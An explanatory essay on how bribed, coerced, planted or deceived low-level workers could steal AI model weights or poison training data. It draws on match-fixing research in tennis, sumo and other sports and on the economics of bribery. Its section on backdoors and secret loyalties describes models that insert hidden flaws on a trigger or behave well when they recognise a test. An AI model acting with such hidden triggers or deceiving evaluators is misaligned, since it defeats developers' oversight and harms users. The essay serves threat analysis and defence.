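# Low-level insiders as a route to compromising AI training and model weights

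## What is a low-level insider, and what in an AI system could one compromise?

A low-level insider is an employee or contractor who has legitimate access to an organization's systems, data or premises but little pay, rank or visibility. The companies that build large AI models depend on many such people. Some write and grade the examples a model learns from, often from home and through an intermediary company. Others look for faults in finished models or maintain the machines that run them. An outsider who bribed, threatened or tricked one of these workers could steal the model or make a hidden change to its behavior.

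The focus on junior people comes from research on match-fixing in sport, which means arranging the result of a contest, or an event within it, usually to win bets. Investigators have found that the corrupter (the outside person or group that pays, pressures or deceives an insider) often approaches someone poorly paid and little noticed whose actions can still decide an outcome, such as a lower-ranked professional tennis player. The hypothesis for AI is that corrupters look for the same combination of low pay, low visibility and large influence over an outcome, and that some AI jobs have all three. Low pay makes a small bribe tempting, low visibility makes it unlikely that anyone will notice odd work or wonder about the person doing it, and influence lets the insider bring about the outcome the corrupter wants.

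Some jobs in AI have low pay and low visibility. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer based largely on reporting from 2023 and 2024, describes data labelers, who write, rate or correct examples used to train or test a model. Some labelers in Kenya earned as little as $2 an hour, while those in the United States might make $10 to $25 for the same type of work. Some labelers knew their project only by a code name such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" and did not know what they were training an AI system to do.

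Influence is harder to establish. A tennis player can lose a set alone, whereas a data labeler supplies only a small part of a dataset to which many others contribute. Employers also tend to give the most power to the people they pay best. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out executives for scrutiny because executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. But Banerjee and Aarne add that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training systems, data and model weights, and attract less attention than executives do. A junior engineer at a leading developer therefore has influence and low visibility, but not low pay. Most jobs probably fit the profile only in part.

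### Five ways to become an insider threat

Security agencies define an insider by access, regardless of intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Britain's National Protective Security Authority used to reserve the word for people who exploited their access or intended to. It dropped that condition in May 2023, partly because people with no bad intent also cause harm, and partly because the old wording did not distinguish everyone inside an organization from the few who become a danger to it. Under the access definition, a labeler who works for a subcontractor and has never spoken to the AI developer can still be an insider.

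What matters for a study of corruption is how the person comes to do harm, and five cases need separating.

A bribed insider acts for money or some other benefit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, groups bribery with softer kinds of cooperation, such as an authorized user doing something "as a favor".

A coerced insider acts under threat, which may be physical, legal or financial. Corrupters often create the threat themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a pattern in which the corrupter persuades someone to take a seemingly minor improper step, then tells them it was a serious offense and threatens to report it. Someone who began by accepting a favor can end up under coercion.

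A planted insider worked for the corrupter before taking the job, and may hold it under a false identity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this candidate placement and consider it costly but highly effective, since a capable state can train its people for years before choosing where to send them. A cheaper version is deceptive remote hiring, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists among the threats to AI developers. A false identity needs much less preparation for a worker who appears only as an account on a labeling platform than for someone in a research post.

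An aggrieved insider may act without a corrupter. CISA notes that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a withheld bonus or a dismissal. Corrupters also look for aggrieved people, so the same insider can be motivated by both a grievance and a bribe.

A deceived insider does harm without knowing it. Intelligence officers practice elicitation, which means steering an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person reveals something sensitive. A labeler could be deceived more simply, with falsified instructions. The secrecy that Privacy International describes makes this easier, because a worker who doesn't know a project's purpose has little basis for noticing that its instructions have become strange.

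A measure that works against one kind of insider may do nothing about another. A pay rise might make a bribe less tempting, but it will not deter someone who took the job on a foreign agency's orders. An identity check could catch that person, but it would not screen out an honest employee whom someone tries to corrupt later.

### Who handles a model as it is made

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and the amount of human labor varies greatly between stages.

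Development starts with pre-training, in which the model acquires general knowledge of language and the world by processing a very large amount of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for its model Claude Opus 5, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The sources include public web crawls, licensed material, private datasets bought or obtained from third parties, conversations that users allowed the company to use, and text that other AI models generated. Few people read any of it closely. Among staff, the engineers who choose the sources and write the filters have the most influence at this stage, although anybody who publishes on the web may contribute a little.

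Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, and the *International AI Safety Report* calls this stage highly labor-intensive. In one part of it, people write good answers to prompts, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers. Both generalists and specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, write these demonstrations, and much of this work comes from outside the developer. The document that accompanied Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data.

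Preference data is cheaper to produce. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. A rater's judgments therefore affect answers that no person ever rated, which is the main reason to think that someone so junior might have real influence. However, the reward model is trained on all the raters' choices, so honest raters dilute the effect of a corrupt one.

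For mathematics, programming and similar work, developers rely more on reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a task, or a small simulated workplace, with an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. Engineers or outside suppliers write both the task and the check. Fewer people are involved than in rating, but each has more effect, because a faulty check rewards the wrong behavior every time training uses it.

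Safety testing comes next, though in practice developers alternate between testing and further training until the results satisfy them. Red-teamers, people hired to find a model's failures before others do, try to provoke dangerous or dishonest output. Not all are in-house specialists. A profile page titled *Anthropic* summarizes the document the company published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. It lists adversarial testing, safety evaluation and preference selection as work for crowd workers. A corrupt tester might let a failure through just by leaving it out of a report.

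Finally, the developer has to store the weights and run the model for its users. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. Infrastructure engineers, data-center technicians and staff at cloud providers may be able to reach the weights. Data labelers normally can't, because their work requires only text on a screen.

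According to the *International AI Safety Report*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. This makes post-training, the stage that uses the most outside labor, more important. Developers are also replacing some of that labor with AI-generated text, so a corrupter has fewer people to approach, though each of them may have more influence.

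### Taking a model and tampering with it

Information security separates confidentiality, which means keeping sensitive things secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems free of unauthorized changes. If a data-center technician copies a file of weights and sells it to a rival company, that is a breach of confidentiality. The developer's own model works exactly as before, but the rival now has it too. If someone pays raters to prefer answers recommending a certain brand of medicine, and the finished model recommends that brand more often than it otherwise would, that is a breach of integrity, even though nothing was stolen.

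An insider could take more than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. These may leak through a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen, whereas weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. In 2025 the team consulted 20 specialists, who consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the most serious category of threat to such secrets. An insider could also give others access to an unreleased model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to the risks of models used inside the companies that built them, includes both employees and contractors among the people who might misuse privileged access.

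*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research program of the American intelligence community, treats theft and tampering together because an insider with valid credentials can do either without the break-in an outsider would need. It also cites an intern's alleged sabotage of model training as a sign that junior staff can be a substantial threat. The point about credentials is sound, but low-level jobs differ in what they give access to. A technician may work close to the weights but have no role in the training data, while a labeler may handle that data without getting near the weights.

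### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what the model learns. An outsider can attempt it in pre-training by publishing material on the web, but the developer may not collect the material or may filter it out. Post-training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs an insider to reach it. The exception they give is the feedback buttons in a public chatbot, which any user can press. They expect insiders to succeed more often because insiders can study the developer's filters and because companies probably vet post-training data less strictly. A typical labeler can't see the filters, so only the laxer vetting would help them.

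A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a programming model might write sound code unless a file contains a particular company's name, in which case it adds a security flaw. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, since testers who never use the trigger see only normal behavior. Backdoors are already feasible, and Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create one.

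A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in a model to advance one party's interests, and it needs no particular trigger. It would be harder to detect than a crude bias, which shows up when someone asks about the subject often enough, because the model would pursue its aim across many situations and behave well when it recognized a test. Banerjee and Aarne think that the same poisoning technique might produce either a simple backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. They judged at the time that models still lacked the awareness and independence for a full secret loyalty but might soon have them, and models have improved since.

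They also doubt that criminals would bother to change a model's behavior, which they argue earns little compared with stealing its weights or holding a company's files to ransom. If they are right, the analogy with sport is weaker, because a match-fixer normally wants to win a bet. The analogy can still partly hold, since the corrupter and the insider can have different motives. A foreign intelligence service with no interest in profit can still recruit someone who needs the money.

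## Whom have match-fixers corrupted, and how?

The best evidence on whom corrupters approach comes from tennis, because the sport's governing bodies appointed outsiders to investigate it. In almost three years of work on *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis*, Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin (2018) took evidence from more than 200 officials, tournament directors, regulators and bookmakers, interviewed about 115 players, and read the files of the Tennis Integrity Unit, then the sport's own investigators. They concluded that the problem lay mainly in the lower levels of the professional game, and more among men than among women. They found some evidence of trouble on the main tours and at the four Grand Slam tournaments, but not a widespread problem.

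### What the tennis review found

Most professional tennis players lose money. The review estimated that only the top 250 to 350 of about 14,000 nominal professionals earn enough to break even. A 2014 study by the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which runs the lowest tier of tournaments, put the break-even point at 336th in the men's rankings and 253rd in the women's, without counting the cost of a coach. A year of competing cost roughly $39,000 for a man and $40,000 for a woman. The winner of one of the smallest tournaments rarely received more than $4,000, so a player at that level had to win about ten a year to cover expenses. A player who lost in the first round of an event on the main men's tour typically earned over $10,000.

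The review also emailed an anonymous survey to more than 20,000 players, and 3,218 replied. Of these, 14.5 percent, or roughly 460 people, said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing, defined broadly enough to include selling a single point. That figure doesn't measure how many players fix matches, because several respondents may have had the same match in mind, and knowing about a fix is different from taking part in one. Lewis and colleagues also could not tell which way the low response rate skewed the result, since the players who didn't answer may have included both guilty players and honest ones who had seen nothing and thought the survey a waste of time.

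Three quarters of the men who knew of fixing said it had happened at the lowest level. About a third had seen it at Challenger tournaments, the tier between the lowest level and the main tour, and 11 percent at a Grand Slam. These figures may overstate how concentrated fixing is at the lowest level, because over 80 percent of the respondents played mainly at that level and would naturally report what went on there.

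In interviews, several players said that someone had asked them to fix a match, usually at a small tournament where strangers could walk up to them. One bookmaker saw signs of up to two or three fixed matches a day in ITF tournaments between October and the end of the year.

The Integrity Unit's records of alerts allow a fairer comparison because they cover every level of the sport. Most alerts are reports from a bookmaker or monitor that betting on a match looks abnormal, and the rest are tips from players, the public or the press. No alert proves that a match was fixed. Between 2013 and 2017 the Unit received 646 alerts about the lowest level and 29 about Grand Slams, but the lowest level also has far more matches, so the table divides the review's alert counts by its counts of matches open to betting.

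| Level | Matches open to betting, 2013–17 | All alerts per 1,000 matches | Suspicious-betting alerts per 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (tournaments with $15,000 or $25,000 in prizes) | 276,523 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Middle (Challengers and similar women's events) | 74,748 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Main tours | 41,732 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Grand Slams | 11,768 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The lowest level had the fewest alerts per match when all kinds were counted. Its rate was higher than that of the main tours only when tips were excluded, and even then the middle level had the highest rate. Players at the middle level mostly rank between about 150th and 350th, so many are close to breaking even. The order changed in 2018, when the review projected 8.1 alerts per 1,000 matches at the smallest men's tournaments and 6.7 at Challengers. These figures support the view that fixing is more common below the top of the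 sport, but not that the poorest players are always the most likely to fix matches. Corrupters also need a betting market big enough to take their bets, and the middle level may have offered a better mix of needy players and willing bookmakers.

### Why an obscure match is worth fixing

Bookmakers set odds on a tennis match on the assumption that both players are trying. Someone who knows that one of them will lose the second set can bet on it at odds meant for an unlikely event. This works at a tiny tournament as well as at Wimbledon, as long as a bookmaker offers bets on the match.

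For a long time there was little betting on the lowest level of professional tennis, because there was no reliable way to follow the score. In 2012 the International Tennis Federation (ITF) began selling live scores from its tournaments to Sportradar, a data company that supplies bookmakers. A year later people could bet on 40,000 matches at the lowest level, and by 2016 on more than 60,000. Over the same three years, alerts about those matches rose from 15 to 240. That rise was much too steep to be explained by the number of matches alone, though some of it probably came from bookmakers watching and reporting more. Lewis and colleagues saw a strong causal link between the sale of data and the growth of betting, and recommended ending the sale for the smallest tournaments.

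Tennis also makes the fixer's job easy. A singles player can act alone, and can often throw a set and still win the match. A bettor can profit from one game or even one point, which a player can lose with a double fault. The smallest tournaments may have no spectators and only one official on court.

Players also perform poorly for many reasons unrelated to betting. Some deliberately underperform, which players call "tanking", to save their strength for a tournament with more prize money the following week. Only a man's best 18 tournaments of the year count towards his ranking, or a woman's best 16 towards hers, so an early defeat may not hurt their ranking. An injured player may also turn up and lose because withdrawing carries a penalty. An observer who sees someone give up in the second set therefore can't tell whether the player was bribed, is injured or wants to leave for the next tournament.

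### The umpire who records the score

A fixer who has corrupted an umpire does not need a corrupt player. At small tournaments, the chair umpire enters each point in a handheld device that sends the score directly to the betting markets. Mulcahy's *Decision on Liability and Sanction* ruled in July 2022 on three Tunisian umpires who, according to investigators, had called the correct score aloud while entering a false one. The players had no reason to complain because the score on court was right, but bookmakers paid out on the score from the device.

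The umpires had apparently overlooked the device's microphone, which had recorded sound since about the end of 2018. Investigators from the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which replaced the Integrity Unit, could therefore compare what an umpire said with what he entered. They then checked any difference against bookmakers' reports of suspicious bets.

In one match in October 2020, the umpire Majd Affi announced that a player had won the game. But his scoring device showed the other player winning that point, followed by three more points that supposedly lasted one second each. Bettors using accounts opened two days earlier had bet on the score that these false entries produced. Bookmakers had stopped offering bets on Affi's matches by then, but they offered bets on this one because he had selected another umpire's name on the device.

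Affi did not take part in the hearing. The other two umpires, Mohamed Ghassen Snene and Abderahim Gharsallah, blamed tiredness, cracked screens and colleagues who had set up the devices. Gharsallah pointed out that his bank account showed no suspicious transactions, and investigators never found evidence that any of the three had been paid. Mulcahy did not believe that accidents would so often match the bets. She found 20 of the 27 match charges proved, at least in part, and banned Affi for 20 years and the others for seven years each.

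The case depended heavily on the recordings. Of the seven charges that failed, three concerned matches from 2016 and 2017, before the devices stored sound, and in the other four the recording agreed with the entries. At one tournament in 2016, a bettor in Tunisia won all ten of his bets across two of Affi's matches, at combined odds of almost 82,000 to 1. Mulcahy considered even this insufficient without evidence that the umpire had entered something false.

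Match-fixers can buy this sort of help cheaply. Mulcahy's decision also describes Daniel Zeferino, a Portuguese umpire who admitted manipulating the scores of six matches and received €1,200 in all. He was a captain in his country's air force, so he had another career and some standing to lose. In August 2025, ITIA's *Francesco Totaro, Murod Abdurakhimov, Artsiom Dabryian, Luc Fomba and Imran Sibille sanctioned* announced penalties for two more officials from outside Tunisia, an Italian and an Uzbek, who had also manipulated scoring data.

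The person who records an outcome can be as useful to a corrupter as the person who produces it, because bookmakers pay according to the record. The recorder may also be safer to use, since anyone looking for a fix will be watching the players. A rater who marks the worse of two AI answers as better does something close to what Affi did.

### How one network recruited its players

Grigor Sargsyan, a law student in Brussels with no background in professional tennis, built a network of more than 180 players between 2014 and his arrest in 2018. The Washington Post's *The maestro* draws on over 30,000 text messages, European police files and ten hours of interviews with him to reconstruct how he did it. Martirosyan's *Belgian-Armenian Gets Five Years for Global Tennis Match-Fixing* reports that a Belgian court sentenced him to five years in prison in June 2023, and that 27 other members of the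 syndicate also stood trial.

Sargsyan read about a tournament in the small Belgian city of Arlon with less than $25,000 in total prize money, and went to the players' hotel to look for someone who seemed desperate. He expected the neediest players to come from Latin America or North Africa. In the lobby he found a young Latin American stringing his own racket, asked whether he liked gambling, and offered him money to lose the second set 6–0. The player accepted at once. The bookmaker's odds were 11 to 1, which implied a chance of about 8 percent at most. Sargsyan had brought $350, most of his savings. He won nearly $4,000, paid the player about $600, and asked him whether he knew anyone else who might be interested.

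Later approaches were more patient. Sargsyan introduced himself as a "sponsor" and lifelong tennis fan, made a point of casually showing his Rolex, and invited players to expensive restaurants. He paid for a French player's engagement ring and flew a Chilean player's mother to her son's wedding. He wondered aloud how something so easy could be a crime. He sometimes paid more than promised, or paid even when a fix failed, to keep players happy.

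He usually asked for something small. A player who would have refused to throw a match could tell himself that a set didn't matter much. The fixer offered one Bulgarian player €1,000 to lose her first service game and €1,200 to lose her second, and did not mind if she won the match. Karim Hossam, once the best professional player in Africa, received an offer of $2,500 for a set when his father had cancer and the family business was failing.

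Sargsyan paid promptly. He delivered cash at railway stations, and in one month he made 22 trips between Belgium and Paris carrying envelopes of it. Associates sent other payments by money transfer. Hollander (2024), in *Decision of the Anti-Corruption Hearing Officer*, lists six transfers of $300 to $2,000 to the Argentine player Agustín Moyano, from people whose names he said he did not recognize. Moyano called the money sponsorship but had no paperwork for it. He also said that in late 2016 the sponsor had demanded the money back, which frightened him and helped persuade him to retire. Hollander did not believe him, largely because more money arrived over the following year or so. The pretense of sponsorship evidently gave recruits a cover story as well as a reason to accept a stranger's money.

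The network grew mostly through people the players already trusted. Hossam answered Sargsyan's first message because a Moroccan friend had passed on his number. Once Sargsyan offered him a commission for new recruits, Hossam brought in his younger brother Youssef, a more talented player who needed money for his training academy. Youssef was shocked when his brother first suggested it, but felt it would be selfish to refuse after all his family had spent on him. In the Moyano case, a Spanish player told investigators that two friends had relayed an offer of €500 or €700 for losing a point or a break of serve. He refused at first, but accepted when he needed the money. Hollander would not convict on the player's word alone because the player had refused to testify.

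The most productive recruiter was Sebastian Rivera, a coach at a well-known tennis club in California. According to the Belgian authorities, he supplied 34 players and earned at least $90,000 in commission. In the sport's own, narrower case against him, Mulcahy (2022), in *Decision on Sanction*, banned him for life for 64 offenses. His known illicit earnings in that case were about $35,000, and three players admitted fixing matches at his request. Coaches hear early about injuries and money troubles. When a Slovak player told Rivera that her knee hurt, he replied that she could sell her match. She could not afford surgery and thought her career was over. She earned $10,000 from her first fix and had made about $50,000 within a few months.

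Sargsyan also recruited people outside tennis. InDaily's *“Maestro” behind huge tennis match-fixing ring, say investigators* (2019) describes "mules" whom he paid a few euros to place bets too small to attract attention. The mules knew little and were easy to replace.

Most players cooperated for money and out of goodwill, and threats came late, if at all. As the police closed in, Sargsyan began to snap at players who failed to lose or who lost too obviously, and after one match in Egypt went wrong he texted Rivera, "I will break his legs." In the intelligence method that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, by contrast, the corrupter uses a minor lapse to blackmail the target. Match-fixers have reason to stay on good terms with players because they may want to use the same player again the next month.

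Some of his recruits had once ranked in the top 150. ITIA's *Six tennis players sanctioned for historic corruption offenses*, from January 2025, covers players whose best singles rankings ran from 116th to 1,343rd, and ITIA (2023) sanctioned a Belgian who had once ranked 143rd. However, a career-high ranking overstates the standing of a player who took money well after his peak. The man who reached 116th did so in 2010, but his offenses date from 2017 or 2018, when he was in his mid-thirties.

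### Highly paid athletes and referees

Match-fixers do approach rich players. Novak Djokovic has said that someone once offered him $200,000 to lose a first-round match in Russia, many times what Sargsyan's recruits received for a set. Poverty also can't explain the involvement of some people in recent prosecutions in the United States.

One group of basketball cases fits the tennis pattern fairly well. Shane Hennen, a Las Vegas bettor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to bribing players in American college basketball and the Chinese professional league (KTOP-AM, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*, 2026). The players agreed to underperform so that their team would fail to "cover the spread", the margin set by bookmakers. If bookmakers expect a team to win by ten points and it wins by six, people who bet against it collect, and the corrupt player can still win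 the game. As in tennis, the fixers used specialist recruiters. Jalen Smith, the first person sentenced, received six years. Tupikova (*NCAA Point-Shaving Fixer Jalen Smith Sentenced to Six Years*, 2026) calls him the scheme's most prolific recruiter.

Hennen also pleaded guilty in a separate case about using nonpublic information to bet on the National Basketball Association (NBA), whose regular players earn millions of dollars a year. The case also involves the former NBA player Terry Rozier, but Hennen's plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. The scheme shows that a well-placed insider could sell information without playing badly. News that a star will leave a game early is valuable to anyone betting on how many points he will score.

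In a similar baseball case, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers in November 2025 with taking bribes to throw particular pitches in ways agreed with bettors. Both pleaded not guilty. One had a five-year contract worth $20 million, while the alleged bribes were a few thousand dollars each. If the charges are right, low pay does not explain his corruption. A deliberately bad pitch is much like a tennis player's deliberate double fault, because the pitcher alone controls it and every pitcher throws some bad pitches.

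Referees are closer to the original profile. In 2005 a German court convicted Robert Hoyzer, a young football referee who worked mostly below the top division. In a 2004 cup match, he awarded dubious penalties and sent off a player, and a first-division club lost to one from the third tier. A gambler paid him about €67,000 over several matches and gave him a television. Hoyzer was little known and modestly paid, and a referee can change a result with one judgment call.

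The Turkish referees' scandal is larger but provides less evidence of match-fixing. In October 2025 the Turkish Football Federation announced that 371 of the 571 referees in its professional leagues had betting accounts and that 152 of them were actively gambling. The rules forbid referees to bet, and a referee with gambling debts would be easier to bribe or blackmail. The federation's figures do not show how many of the referees who bet, if any, also fixed matches.

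In nearly all of these cases, the insider did something small that one person could do alone and that had an innocent explanation. The insiders' pay varied far more than what they did: many were poorly paid, but fixers also corrupted some who were not.

### Which fixes come to light

Any count of people caught fixing tennis matches will include many poorly paid players, partly because most players are poorly paid. If 336 men and 253 women break even, about 96 percent of the sport's 14,000 professionals do not. Even if income had no effect on honesty, about 96 percent of corrupt players would lose money at tennis. For the same reason, the record of prosecutions is weaker evidence that low pay leads to corruption. Before April 2018 the Integrity Unit won 35 cases against players, almost all of them ranked outside the top 500. The top 500 men and top 500 women make up only 7 percent of the profession,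 so about 32 or 33 of the 35 would be expected to come from outside that group even if ranking had no effect on corruption. Alert rates per match are better evidence because they account for the number of matches at each level.

Alerts are also biased, in two opposite directions. Lewis and colleagues note that fixes at the lowest level are less likely to be discovered, since hardly anyone is watching. But a large bet that might pass unnoticed on a Grand Slam match stands out on an obscure one. A careful fixer splits the money among mules, and many of the hundreds of matches that Sargsyan fixed never produced an alert. Players rarely report what the alerts miss. Among survey respondents who knew first-hand of corrupt activity, 35 percent said that players "never" or "rarely" report it, and only about 6 percent said that they usually or always do.

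A single investigation can also dominate the record of known cases. Belgian police seized the phones of one man who had sought out struggling players, and the bans that followed reflect his choice of targets. Someone who dealt with two or three top players through a trusted friend would leave fewer messages and fewer people able to confess. Players' explanations after being caught also call for some caution, because hardship is the most sympathetic reason for taking a bribe.

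Sargsyan's account of his trip to Arlon avoids part of this problem because it describes the people he looked for, whether or not anyone caught them later. But he is only one fixer. He also describes himself as a kind of Robin Hood who paid back the sport's poorest players, which gives him a motive to remember them as poor.

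## Does poor pay explain who takes bribes, and does better pay prevent it?

Sargsyan looked for players who needed money, and it seems obvious that need makes a bribe tempting. Economists usually explain the effect of pay differently, by arguing that a better-paid worker has more to lose.

### The smallest bribe worth taking

The standard calculation goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). An official earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. If she takes a bribe b, there is a probability p that she is caught, loses both the bribe and her job, and earns v instead. Otherwise she keeps her wage and the bribe. In *Corruption Lecture 2*, an MIT lecture, Olken writes that she is indifferent when w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), so the smallest bribe that would tempt her is b = (w − v)p / (1 − p).

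A fuller version includes punishment and conscience. A person accepts if

(1 − p)b > p(F + R) + m

where F is the penalty, R is the value of keeping the job over the next-best one, and m is the moral cost, meaning the sum it would take to overcome the person's reluctance to do wrong.

Suppose a job pays $200 a month more than the worker could earn elsewhere and will last another 24 months, so R is $4,800. The penalty is $2,000, the chance of detection is 10 percent, and the worker has no scruples (m = 0). This worker would accept any bribe above about $756. The table changes one of these values at a time.

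| Change | Smallest acceptable bribe |
|---|---|
| None | $756 |
| Pay rises by $600 a month | $2,356 |
| Chance of detection rises to 50 percent | $6,800 |
| Chance of detection falls to 1 percent | $69 |
| Only three months of the job remain | $289 |

The pay rise costs the employer $14,400 per worker over two years and raises the price of a bribe by $1,600. The employer has to give it to everyone a corrupter might approach, while the corrupter may need only one of them. With a thousand workers, the employer would spend $14.4 million to make a single bribe $1,600 more expensive. Better detection also costs money, which the formula doesn't include, but a check that covers many workers at once could easily be cheaper.

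The effect of higher pay also depends on the chance of detection. At a 50 percent chance, every extra dollar of R adds a dollar to the smallest acceptable bribe. At 10 percent it adds 11 cents, and at 1 percent about one cent. If there is no chance of detection, a pay rise has no effect, at least through this mechanism.

Pay matters here only relative to what the worker could earn elsewhere. A data labeler who earns $2 an hour where other work pays $1 has something to lose. An engineer with three job offers may lose very little if dismissed quietly, though a public scandal would do far more damage.

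### What the corrupter gets for the money

The corrupter makes a similar calculation. A bribe is worth offering if qG − b − x > 0, where G is the gain from changing the outcome, q is the chance that this insider can change it, and x is the expected cost of exposure.

If an outcome is worth $100,000 to a corrupter, a worker who would accept $800 but has only a 0.5 percent chance of changing it offers an expected return of $500, a loss of $300. Another worker who wants $20,000 and has a 60 percent chance offers an expected return of $60,000, a gain of $40,000. A corrupter should therefore look for the most influence per dollar rather than the lowest price. The Portuguese umpire who manipulated six matches for €1,200 was an unusually good buy because he controlled the official score and asked for so little.

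Bribing several weak insiders is a poor substitute for bribing a strong one, because each additional person approached might report it. If each person has a 5 percent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one of ten will is about 40 percent.

Low pay can still help a briber decide whom to approach. An outsider can't see a stranger's conscience or debts, but can see signs of low pay, such as a tennis player stringing his own rackets. So poorly paid people may receive more offers even if they are no more likely than anyone else to accept one.

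### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

*Winning Isn't Everything*, a 2002 study by Duggan and Levitt, found widespread match-fixing in elite Japanese sumo, where many wrestlers were well paid. The wrestler ranked fortieth earned an estimated $170,000 a year. Only wrestlers ranked below about 66th were poor, with the seventieth earning around $15,000.

Each sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and his rank rises or falls with his number of wins. A typical extra win raises him about three places. The eighth raises him about 11, because it turns a losing record into a winning one. Duggan and Levitt roughly estimate that one place is worth $3,000 a year. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has about $33,000 at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins would lose only about $10,000 by being beaten. Both can gain if the opponent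 loses on purpose and gets something in return.

Duggan and Levitt examined over 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good, about 19.6 percent would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 percent and 26 percent. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

After a wrestler won a bout he needed to win, he did unusually badly the next time he met the same opponent, losing about 10 percentage points more often than in their other bouts. By the meeting after that, the results were back to normal. A returned favor can explain this pattern, but extra effort in the bout he needed to win can't. Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the men named as corrupt met, the one who needed the win did 26 percentage points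 better than usual, but bouts involving a man named as honest showed no clear effect.

The fixing disappeared when wrestlers stood to lose more from it, much as the formula predicts. There was no sign of it in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of rigged bouts, when wrestlers presumably thought they were more likely to be caught. It also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for a prize of his own and so had more to lose by giving up a bout.

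Duggan and Levitt's data show that corruption doesn't require poverty. Fixing a match required only that the loser give up much less than the winner gained. They did not compare poor wrestlers with rich ones, so their results can't settle whether poverty makes fixing more likely.

### When a pay rise worked, and when it didn't

Studies of public officials test pay more directly. One looked at 33 public hospitals in Buenos Aires that each bought their own supplies in 1996 and 1997. *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a brief from the anti-corruption research center U4, puts the average salary of the hospitals' purchasing managers at $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could have expected to earn elsewhere. The researchers treated unexplained differences in the prices hospitals paid for medical supplies as a sign of corruption, since a manager who overpays may be taking a share. The measure is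 imperfect because a careless manager can also overpay. They found no relationship between a manager's pay premium and the prices. No manager was fired, disciplined or investigated during the period, so p in the formula was close to zero and managers had little risk of losing the $375.

The city was cracking down on corruption in its hospitals during those same years. According to U4, once Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) separated periods of stronger and weaker monitoring, higher pay did go with less corruption when auditing was moderately intense. Their paper, *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that the prices of basic supplies fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their old level. This partial rebound is typical of such campaigns. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande,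 2012), a review, concluded that corruption responds to incentives but that the effect of a reform often fades as officials find a way around it.

In Venezuelan hospitals, purchasing managers who earned more also paid more for supplies. U4 again points to impunity, noting that 40 percent of hospitals had never investigated possible graft. Some directors may have colluded with their purchasing managers, using both generous salaries and inflated contracts to take money from the hospital. If so, the high pay was part of the corruption rather than a cause of it.

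The best-known case of a pay rise that failed to stop bribery is in Ghana. In July 2010 the government doubled police salaries, partly to end the small bribes that officers demanded at roadside checkpoints. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used truck drivers' records of the delay and payment at each stop on 2,147 trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The drivers' papers were all in order, so they had no offense to bribe their way out of. The researchers compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers on the same road, who did not get the raise, and with officers across the border.

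Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 percent longer pressing for each bribe after the raise, and their average bribe grew by roughly 25 percent, or about 25 cents. They let 19 percent of trucks go without paying, up from 10 percent, but they stopped trucks more often, so a driver paid about the same number of bribes per trip. Although the size of the increase is uncertain, because police bribes may have been following a different trend from customs bribes even before 2010, it would be hard to argue from these data that the raise reduced bribes.

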